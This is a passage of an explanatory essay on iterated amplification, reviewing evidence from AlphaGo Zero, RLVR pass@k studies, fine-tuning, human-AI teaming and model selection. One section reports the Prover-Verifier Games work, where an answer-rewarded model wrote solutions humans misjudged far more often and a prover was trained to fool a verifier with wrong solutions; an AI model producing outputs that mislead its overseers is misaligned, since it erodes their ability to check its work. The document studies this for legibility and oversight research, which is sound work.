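The next program dropped both the human games and the simulated games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which began with a randomly initialised network and learned only by playing itself. Researchers call this kind of training *expert iteration* because a fast policy learns to copy a slow search, the "expert", and the improved policy then makes the search stronger. DeepMind later used the method in single-player games too, with MuZero.

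One network produced both the move probabilities p and an estimate v of who would win. For every move, the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which used p to decide which moves to examine and v to evaluate new positions. The search returned its own move probabilities π, based on how often it had tried each move. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

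where z is the actual result. The first term makes v predict the winner, the second makes p match the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Amplification is the search, and distillation is the training on π and z.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and its strength rose smoothly. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The original AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion, was rated 3,144 using its full search on 176 graphics processors. Repeated rounds of distillation had therefore produced a network that played almost as well without search as the original AlphaGo did with it.

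There are two plausible reasons why the conflict between strength and usefulness didn't stop AlphaGo Zero. First, the network learned to predict the search rather than to win games without it. Suppose the search tries three moves 900, 600 and 100 times. Early in a game, the network's target probabilities are 56%, 38% and 6%. This target keeps some probability on each move the search explored, whereas training a policy only to win without search would favour the single best move. Second, the program mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried.

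Second, AlphaGo Zero had no fast policy whose biased games could distort its evaluations. Its value estimates came from the results of games in which the search chose the moves for both sides. The problem that Gelly, Silver and Tesauro had studied therefore applies to an older design. But the problem with AlphaGo's imitation-learned and reinforcement-learned networks could still occur in any search that relies on a policy to narrow its choices.

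AlphaGo Zero also judged networks by how well they played with search rather than alone. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best one, with both using the full search. If it won more than 55%, it replaced the current best network in generating training games. An equally good network would pass this test by luck only about 2% of the time. The program thus followed the greedy rule, but it ranked networks by amplified performance, which also gave the right choice in the four-policy voting example.

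This is good evidence that a long chain of improvements doesn't have to include deliberately chosen weaker intermediate policies. It doesn't show that such policies would have been useless, since Silver and colleagues didn't compare this chain with one that included them. The earlier experiments leave a similar gap, because each compared policies over a single round of amplification and none tested whether a new policy trained on the better search would reach a higher level.

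### What a winner provides

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) presents AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for iterated amplification. In the comments, Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the learned probabilities tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable.

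Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether iterated amplification is grounded as well, since the chain of consultations eventually ends with someone who has no A to consult. Steiner agreed that this helps when collecting training data. But he thought a difference remained during amplification, because even a simulated game between bad players has a winner, while A has no comparable signal when it works through a question.

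In AlphaGo Zero's training, the rules of Go determined z, so a value estimate that was wrong about the program's own games would eventually conflict with the results. The rules also determined who won the 400-game matches, so the program could compare two amplified policies without anyone judging their moves. Suppose instead that two amplified policies recommend different transit systems for a city. An overseer can't try each system in hundreds of cities and compare the results. If she asks the policies which plan is better, an error they share can affect both the plans and the comparison.

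Christiano said AlphaGo Zero's firmer grounding was part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments. In those experiments, the loop stayed stable without an outside score, but they tested it only on puzzles with known answers.

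## Do language models that answer better also gain more from sampling and further training?

A program can check some of a language model's answers, such as the result of a mathematics problem or code that comes with tests. Researchers have used such checks, instead of games against an opponent, to compare language models before and after training. As in Go, the model that does better on its own doesn't always gain more from the same sampling or further training.

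An overseer can help a model by drawing many samples and keeping a correct one, or by training it further. Drawing samples is a simple form of amplification. Further training changes the model instead of consulting copies of it, so it isn't amplification, but it still affects how much the loop can improve the model. Christiano's definition requires only that A⁺ be good enough to teach B. In practice, B's training often starts from A's weights, as in AlphaGo Zero, so A also has to be easy to improve.

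To show that a weaker intermediate is necessary, an experiment would have to find a model that is initially worse than another on every problem, not just on average, but does better after sampling or further training. It would also have to show that the initially better model couldn't have caught up with more samples or more training. No experiment so far has shown both.

### Sampling before and after reinforcement learning

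*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) usually starts from a *base model*, which has learned to predict text. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used version of RLVR, turns each reward into a weight by subtracting the average reward for that problem and dividing by the standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes solutions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

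Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the gains from repeated sampling. On six sets of mathematics problems, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. The trained models did better on a single sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. They found the same pattern in models for writing code and for solving problems with pictures.

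They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others and on a separate set called MATH500. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Training steps | 821 test problems, 1 sample | 821 test problems, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
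| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 training steps, the trained model was almost three times as accurate as the base model with one sample per test problem, but with 256 samples per problem it solved about 43 fewer problems. The base model therefore gained more from sampling.

Whenever the curves cross, though, the base model must be more likely than the trained one to solve some problems in a single try. This is because drawing equally many samples from both models and using a perfect checker doesn't change which is more likely to solve a given problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model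 missed.

The base model also pulled clearly ahead only as training continued. Early on, when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms at k = 256, three of the trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on the test problems, and all six were slightly ahead on MATH500.

More training of the same kind didn't help the trained model catch up with its base model. Drawing 32 solutions per problem during training, instead of 8, improved its pass@k slightly, but it remained behind. Raising its temperature until its output was as random as the base model's also wasn't enough. However, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. A network of this size can therefore be better with both one sample and many. The loss comes from how RLVR trained the model, so it isn't evidence that a better single-sample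 policy has to amplify worse.

### Lucky guesses

With hundreds of samples, a model can get a right answer by chance. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. A model that could rule out some wrong answers would do better.

Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to see how much this mattered. They took the GSM8K problems that each model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, which gave 25 problems per model. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning on 24 of its problems, and the trained model on 23 of its own. They then removed 12 AIME 2024 problems that the model could guess without reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, they found sound solutions to five out of six for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and four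 out of six for the trained model. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program can't easily pass all its tests by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked many more solutions by using another language model as the judge. Their score, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the *chain of thought*, or CoT) are right. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets ten right answers, only one of them with sound reasoning. Its pass@10 is 0.67 and its CoT-Pass@10 is 0.10.

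They applied this to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained by RLVR. On pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test, because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets the difference was small, since the base model soon found sound solutions. On Minerva the trained model did no better than the base model, perhaps because many Minerva problems are about physics and have free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

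Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the chance that the model's reasoning is sound, α the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. With many samples per problem, the average GRPO weight is

- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a solution with sound reasoning
- −p(α − β)/σ for a solution with flawed reasoning

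where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these weights are about 1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more likely whenever it leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

This argument applies only to the training problems, and Wen and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee improvement on others. It also doesn't imply that training will preserve several sound approaches. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

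The judge was a small language model that sometimes made mistakes. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, and the trained model still scored highly even when every verdict had to be favourable. This is good evidence that lucky guesses inflated the base model's scores on AIME. But it comes from one pair of models and doesn't explain why the curves also crossed on code.

How much luck matters depends on how the overseer uses the samples. A lucky guess is as useful as a sound solution if she has a perfect checker and needs only the answer. But if she wants to distil the reasoning, a lucky guess is a bad example to copy.

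### Longer training and newer tests

Another reply is that the original experiments stopped too early. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged reinforcement learning, and suggested that earlier runs had covered a single domain and ended before real exploration could begin. But it also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In the table above, more steps on one set of mathematics problems made the loss worse, so extra steps alone probably aren't the remedy. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a 2025 project whose trained model had a higher pass@k than its base model for k up to 1,024.

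The total number of problems a model can solve may fall during training even as it learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model couldn't solve in 256 samples became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. The researchers then restricted training to problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Training only on those with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. So the overseer can prevent the loss by choosing the training problems differently, without going back to the base model.

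*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* predicts that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. If each sample has a 2% chance of using the right approach, a batch of eight will miss it 85% of the time. Training can then settle on a wrong approach before ever rewarding the right one. But a model may also have the most to gain on these problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, concludes that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a base model can already do, but may produce new abilities near the edge of its competence.

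The type of problem also matters. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared a pre-trained model with 15 versions trained in different ways, using up to 128 samples. On deductive problems, every trained version beat the original at every number of samples. On inductive problems, where the model has to work out a rule from examples, the original had almost caught up at 128 samples. On analogies, the original rose from about 10% with one sample to 65% with 128, while almost all the trained versions stayed at about 85% however many samples they drew. An overseer who picked the model that gained most from sampling on analogies would therefore have picked the original, even though it finished about 20 points behind almost all the trained versions.

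Training sometimes makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But it was right on 23.5% of single samples, so these problems weren't a severe test of whether training can add new abilities. The paper also reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

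Some crossovers may be caused by the test itself. Base models tend to write longer or less disciplined solutions, so a tight length limit cuts off more of them. In one comparison in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), the limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers. Such a limit can create a crossover by lowering the base model's score on one sample, so that it appears to start behind, or hide a crossover by stopping the base model from catching up. The paper recommends giving both models the same problems and measuring the difference between them directly. Its paired results contradict a common account of crossovers, in which the effect of training on a problem depends only on how often the base model solved it.

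### Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety

Distillation usually works by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions or answers. If fine-tuning reduces the gain from sampling, one round of amplification and distillation could make the next round less effective.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) observed this in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned the models on 30,000 solutions to mathematics problems, going through the set ten times, and tested them along the way. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@k for larger k peaked much earlier and then fell. Gemma increasingly gave the same answer each time it was asked the same question, with nearly the same reasoning.

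The effect is easiest to calculate for two samples. Let m be the average error rate over all problems and v the variance of the error rate from one problem to another. The average pass@2 is then

1 − (m² + v).

A model that fails half the time on every problem has m = 0.5 and v = 0, so its pass@2 is 0.75. If training makes it like policy P in the earlier example, which always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, m becomes 0.4 and v becomes 0.24, and pass@2 falls to 0.60. For larger k, Dang and colleagues derive an upper limit on pass@k that also falls as m or v rises.

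They also prove that reinforcement learning can remove variety in a simplified problem with several equally good actions and one bad one. Training with GRPO, or with an older algorithm called REINFORCE, eventually makes the policy choose only one of the good actions. An action that happens to come up more often early on is reinforced more, so it comes up even more often. With REINFORCE, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevents this, but it keeps the good actions in their starting proportions. A policy that began by choosing one good action four times as often as another will still do so after training.

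Part of the loss occurs because independent samples often repeat an answer. On GSM8K, Gemma's best pass@4 with ordinary sampling was 0.67. Dang and colleagues estimate that it would have been 0.83 if they could have taken the model's four most probable answers instead.

They then tested whether some of the fine-tuned models gained more than others from reinforcement learning. An early version, saved when pass@4 was at its peak, improved more than the final version, which was more accurate on one sample but solved fewer problems when given four. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a weaker intermediate is useful. But the early version was weaker only on average, since its higher pass@4 means it was more likely than the final version to solve some problems.

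Dang and colleagues also tried a third starting point, made by averaging the weights of an early version and the final one. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the final version and a higher pass@k than the early one, and reinforcement learning from it reached higher accuracy with less data than from either of the other two. In the earlier example with policies P and Q, a policy that combined their strengths would have removed the dilemma, but 𝒜 might not have contained one. Here 𝒜 did contain such a policy, and the overseer could build it as long as she had saved the early version.

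A larger model lost less variety. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a broad set of problems, its pass@k on AIME 2024 didn't fall, although pass@k's growth slowed before pass@1's did.

### The same starting score and different gains

Two models can also start with similar scores and gain very different amounts from the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but after 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

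Qwen's early solutions showed more of four habits: checking results, abandoning failing approaches, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that showed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples contained empty reasoning or placeholder text instead, Llama reached only 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't explain the improvement.

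They also prepared a set in which every solution showed the habits but reached a wrong answer. Llama did as well after training on this set as after training on the original one. An overseer who discarded every example with a wrong answer might therefore lose some that would help later training.

But this doesn't show that a weaker intermediate is better, let alone necessary. The wrong examples did only as well as the others. Qwen and Llama played the game about equally well at the start, so the comparison also doesn't show a weaker model overtaking a stronger one. Llama caught up once it had learned the habits, so its size and design didn't prevent it from doing so. It is unclear whether it could have caught up through more reinforcement learning alone. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen only habits that already appear in successful solutions, which would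 make catching up difficult for a model that rarely shows them.

The fine-tuning examples all came from Countdown, so the researchers ran another test with general mathematical text. They selected documents that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then gained about as much as Qwen from reinforcement learning on Countdown. Training it on a control set with few of the habits led to only limited improvement. Size alone didn't produce the habits, since Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

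These results suggest that what distillation copies may affect later rounds. In the 2018 experiments, X learned from questions and final answers but not from the steps between them. A language model trained this way might reproduce the amplified policy's answers without learning the habits that would help it improve further. But Gandhi and colleagues tested only one game, and other tasks may require different habits.

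### Longer pretraining and worse results after fine-tuning

Before any of this training, a language model learns to predict a large body of text. More of this *pretraining* usually makes a better model, but it can also make the model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied saved versions of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, versions trained on more text did better on every benchmark they tried. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on several standard tests, about the same as a version pretrained on half as much text.

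Here the weaker model did finish ahead. Its average score had been lower on every benchmark, although Springer and colleagues didn't report whether it was worse on every question. They repeated each fine-tuning run three times. They also chose the best learning rate for each version separately, so the result doesn't come from using one unsuitable rate for all of them.

The saved versions all came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate was changing, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models (15 to 90 million parameters) from scratch, running the full learning-rate schedule for each amount of text. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

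They explain this with a simple two-layer network that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the network's error by s². If we then add random noise with standard deviation γ to the weights, learning that feature changes the error by at least

s(2dγ² − s),

where d is the number of inputs. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 1 without noise, but raises it by at least 1 with noise. Since the weakest features come last, longer pretraining eventually makes the network worse after the noise, even though it keeps improving before it.

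A smaller learning rate reduces the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. In the small models, even with the learning rate that worked best on the new task, enough pretraining was followed by worse results on that task for two of the six datasets and worse prediction of ordinary text for four.

This is stronger evidence than a difference in gains alone, but it doesn't show that the weaker model is a necessary step. Springer and colleagues didn't rule out other ways of fine-tuning the stronger model successfully, and they found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. They also left reinforcement learning to future work, so the experiments don't show whether longer pretraining reduces the gains from RLVR.

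## Is the strongest assistant the best one for a human to work with?

The Go programs and the sampling experiments amplified their policies with automatic procedures. In iterated amplification a person does the amplifying, so A⁺ also depends on how well she can use the model's answers. She has to decide which to trust, notice mistakes, and build on work she didn't do. A model can get better at answering questions without making any of this easier for her.

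### Where the errors fall

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a simple kind of teamwork. An AI system recommends an answer and reports its confidence p, and a person either accepts the answer or solves the problem herself. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. If she solves the problem, she is right with probability a and pays a further λ in effort. Assuming that she trusts the reported confidence, she does best to accept whenever

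p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

If she is always right, effort costs 0.5 and a mistake costs 1, then she accepts answers with a confidence of at least 75%. Now take two invented assistants that each answer 100 questions and report their confidence accurately:

| | Confident answers | Uncertain answers | Right alone | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60, of which 95% are right | 40, of which 70% are right | 85 | 74 |
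| Y | 80, of which 95% are right | 20, of which 40% are right | 84 | 82 |

With X, she accepts 60 answers, which earn 57 − 3 = 54, and solves 40 problems for 0.5 each. With Y, she accepts 80 answers, which earn 72, and solves 20 problems. Y makes one more error than X on its own, but it saves her a lot of work. That saving can improve accuracy when an overseer's time is limited. If she can solve only 20 problems and must accept the other answers, she ends up with about 91 right answers with X and 96 with Y.

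However, Y is more reliable than X on at least 20 of the questions. When the reported confidence is accurate, a team never does worse with an assistant that is at least as likely to be right on each question, so this procedure is order-preserving under the pointwise ordering. When the reported confidence is inaccurate, the team can do worse with the more reliable assistant. Suppose one assistant is right 70% of the time on every question and reports 70%. The human solves everything herself and scores 50. Another assistant is right 72% of the time on every question but reports 95%, so she accepts all its answers and scores 72 − 28 = 44.

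Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected score, using a simulated person who followed the acceptance rule. On hospital records, this made a linear model 0.4 percentage points less accurate at predicting deaths but raised the expected score from 0.694 to 0.760. However, the expected score also rises when the model is more confident in its correct predictions. When they counted only the actual payoffs, the team's score fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it also fell on the other three real datasets.

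Local optima weren't the cause of the mismatch, which mostly remained when the researchers simplified the data and searched exhaustively. When they searched for the best actual payoffs instead, they found classifiers that made better teams than the standard ones on four of six datasets. A global search that used the wrong score missed these better teammates.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

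A strong player can leave a weaker partner in positions the partner can't handle. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in two team versions of chess. Each team paired a stronger engine with Maia, a program that imitates human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In "hand and brain", the stronger engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses a move for a piece of that type.

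The usual strong partner was Leela, a superhuman engine that learned by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives. *Tree* searches ahead using only Maia's network. *Expector* considers who might play the next two moves, predicts what they would do, and uses Leela to evaluate the resulting positions. *Attuned* is Leela with further training on team games. The table shows each engine's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. In the team games, the opponents were always Leela and Maia.

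| Engine | Alone against Leela | Tag team with Maia | Hand and brain with Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.5% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Expector | 14.0% | 66.5% | 56.5% |
| Attuned | 12.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Maia | 0.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

(The solo scores for Expector and Attuned are for their tag-team versions.)

All three new engines lost heavily to Leela when playing alone but beat it when playing as partners. Weakness alone was no advantage, since a second Maia made a very poor partner. In the tag-team games, Expector's moves lowered its team's winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the moves of Expector's partner lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team.

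Part of this gap comes from traps that Expector set for the opposing Maia, and an overseer has no opponents to trap. A version of Expector that only tried to help its partner scored 57.0%, while one that only set traps scored 62.5%. The benefit also depended on the partner. Expector scored 53.0% when Hamade and colleagues replaced both Maias with a stronger version, and 44.0% when they replaced them with a weakened Stockfish, a very different engine. They didn't test any of the engines with human partners.

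Expector also needed Leela to evaluate positions, so its success doesn't show that an overseer should discard her strongest policy. She might do better to combine that policy with a model of what she is likely to do next.

### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested people in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible.

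Seventy-five people then judged whether solutions were right, with 45 seconds for each, and made 15,983 judgments in total. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the *prover*, against a much smaller *verifier*, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Sometimes they rewarded the prover for right solutions that the verifier accepted, and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. They added the wrong solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the same tricks stopped working. By the end, people could judge the prover's honest solutions as accurately as those of the original model. The prover's accuracy improved about half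 as much as that of a model rewarded only for correct answers.

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other. A person who accepted every answer from the 80% model would have as many right answers as one who found and corrected half of the 60% model's errors. Whether the checkable model is the better choice therefore depends on how many errors the person can correct, and the experiment measured only whether people could recognise them.

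### Can the strong model explain itself?

An overseer may be able to get both accuracy and legibility by using two models. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find the answer and a second write a readable justification, and Kim and Lee tried this with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their solver was right on 57.0% of test problems. A separate translator rewrote its solutions in a form meant to be easier to check, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were right. A single model trained to do both jobs was right on only 22.3%.

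This suggests that much of the tax comes from using one piece of text for two purposes. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their single model may have done badly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. The training relied on known answers to avoid rewarding the translator for making a wrong solution convincing, and an overseer may not have those answers.

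More capable models don't necessarily write more useful reasoning by default. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, 2026) tested how well weaker models could finish a task when given an incomplete piece of reasoning, using 84,000 pieces from 12 models. Reasoning from the highest-performing models was among the least helpful. These models hadn't written their reasoning for a weaker reader, though, so they might give better explanations if asked.

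As in the RLVR experiments, a right answer can come with flawed reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports flawed reasoning in 31.6% of the right answers that very small models gave to the hardest problems in its test. Other models, trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems, gave the right answer to 82% of problems of familiar kinds without ever writing a valid solution. An overseer who judged these models by their reasoning would reject many right answers.

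A simpler remedy is to tell people when to trust the assistant. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people classified 78.0% of cases correctly without help and 79.0% when they saw an AI system's answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the system also explained its confidence, they reached 82.5%.

### Teams with stronger models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks these results down by which partner was stronger. Teams did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger (by 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger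 (by 0.54).

A team with a stronger AI can still score higher, even if it does worse than the AI would alone. Suppose a person scores 60 alone. With an AI that scores 50, the team might score 65, which is 5 points above its better member. With an AI that scores 90, the team might score 80, which is 10 points below its better member but 15 points above the first team.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis for generative AI with results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI was the stronger partner, which favours strong assistants. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and AI agents extracted the data with only small checks by the researchers.

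Fewer studies compare weaker and stronger assistants on the same task. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people used models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to find information in documents. They were significantly more accurate with the 8-billion-parameter model than with the smallest one, and they outperformed the model alone at every size. *ChatBench* (2025) tried to predict how accurately people would answer each question with a model, based on how accurately the person and the model answered it alone. Predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of at most 0.63, so solo performance was a useful but rough guide.

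Stronger models may also be better at deciding when to involve a person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, gave a model and a person separate pieces in a maze and let the model choose who moved on each turn. Three models that could solve the mazes alone, including GPT 5.6 Sol, involved the person in about 80% of first moves when the person's route was shorter and almost never otherwise. Command R, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, wasn't selective in this way. The only human players were four of the researchers, so the study is weak evidence of how other people would fare.

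### From one session to many rounds

These studies mostly test whether AI helps a person, but the loop also requires the person to improve on what the AI does alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Distilling the physicians' assisted answers would have trained the next model on worse answers than GPT-4 gave alone.

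The accept-or-solve procedure can also stall. With the costs in the earlier example, once an assistant is at least 75% confident on every question, the person accepts everything, so A⁺ gives the same answers as A even though she could have corrected every error.

But most participants in these experiments used an assistant much more simply than Christiano's overseer would, since she has a day for each question and many copies of the assistant. Vaccaro and colleagues' update found better results when people and AI divided the work, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The studies weren't designed to test whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

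Using many copies of an assistant carries its own risk because their evidence overlaps. Suppose a person has ten independent, equally informative clues, and her assistant has one of the same ten. If she counts that clue twice, her judgment is only as reliable as one based on about 9.3 independent clues. With a better-informed assistant that has three of the ten, the figure falls to 8.9. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proves that a more capable AI can make a fully trusting person less accurate in this way when she already has more than half of the AI's clues. Someone who allows for the overlap never does worse than either source alone. An overseer would also be double-counting evidence if she took agreement among copies of one model as independent confirmation.

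*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that groups of three human raters corrected fewer of a model's errors when they had AI assistance. If this happened in every round, the overseer would contribute less and less as the model improved.

None of these experiments trained a new model on the team's answers and then gave that model back to the team. Kirchner and colleagues ran several rounds, but they restarted both models from their original weights each time and carried forward only the verifier's training examples. These experiments therefore can't show whether a more legible but less accurate policy would lead to a better one several rounds later.

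## How can one tell which policy to amplify next?

An overseer who has trained several candidates for the next round wants to know which will amplify best. She can compare how well they answer questions on their own, look for other signs of promise, amplify each one as a trial, or continue the loop from each for several rounds. She learns more from the longer trials, but they require far more resources.

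### Direct performance

The simplest score is the share of questions that a candidate policy answers correctly on its own, which requires one fast answer per question. In the Go and voting examples, choosing by this score led to the wrong policy because the score doesn't account for how the amplification procedure would use the policy's errors. It may still be useful in other cases.

Developers of reasoning models face a similar choice. They usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning, and they often assume that the best model after fine-tuning will also be the best after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million processor-hours. In one set of experiments, they took all the worked solutions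 from one source but varied the number of solutions and of passes through them. In another, they kept the training procedure fixed and varied the solutions, for example by using only the shortest or the longest. They then trained the models further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems.

The table shows how well three measurements, made before reinforcement learning, predicted the ranking of the models afterwards. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

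| Measured before reinforcement learning | Llama, varied amount | Mistral, varied amount | Llama, varied solutions | Mistral, varied solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Direct performance (pass@1) was a fair guide, but the other two measurements were better. The differences are less certain than they look because the first column covers only 16 models and the second only 10. Kang and colleagues also tried to predict the actual final scores by fitting a line to half of the models and testing it on the rest. For the Mistral models in the second column, pass@1 explained 29% of the variation, pass@64 explained 57% and held-out loss 79%, with standard errors of 26 to 38 percentage points.

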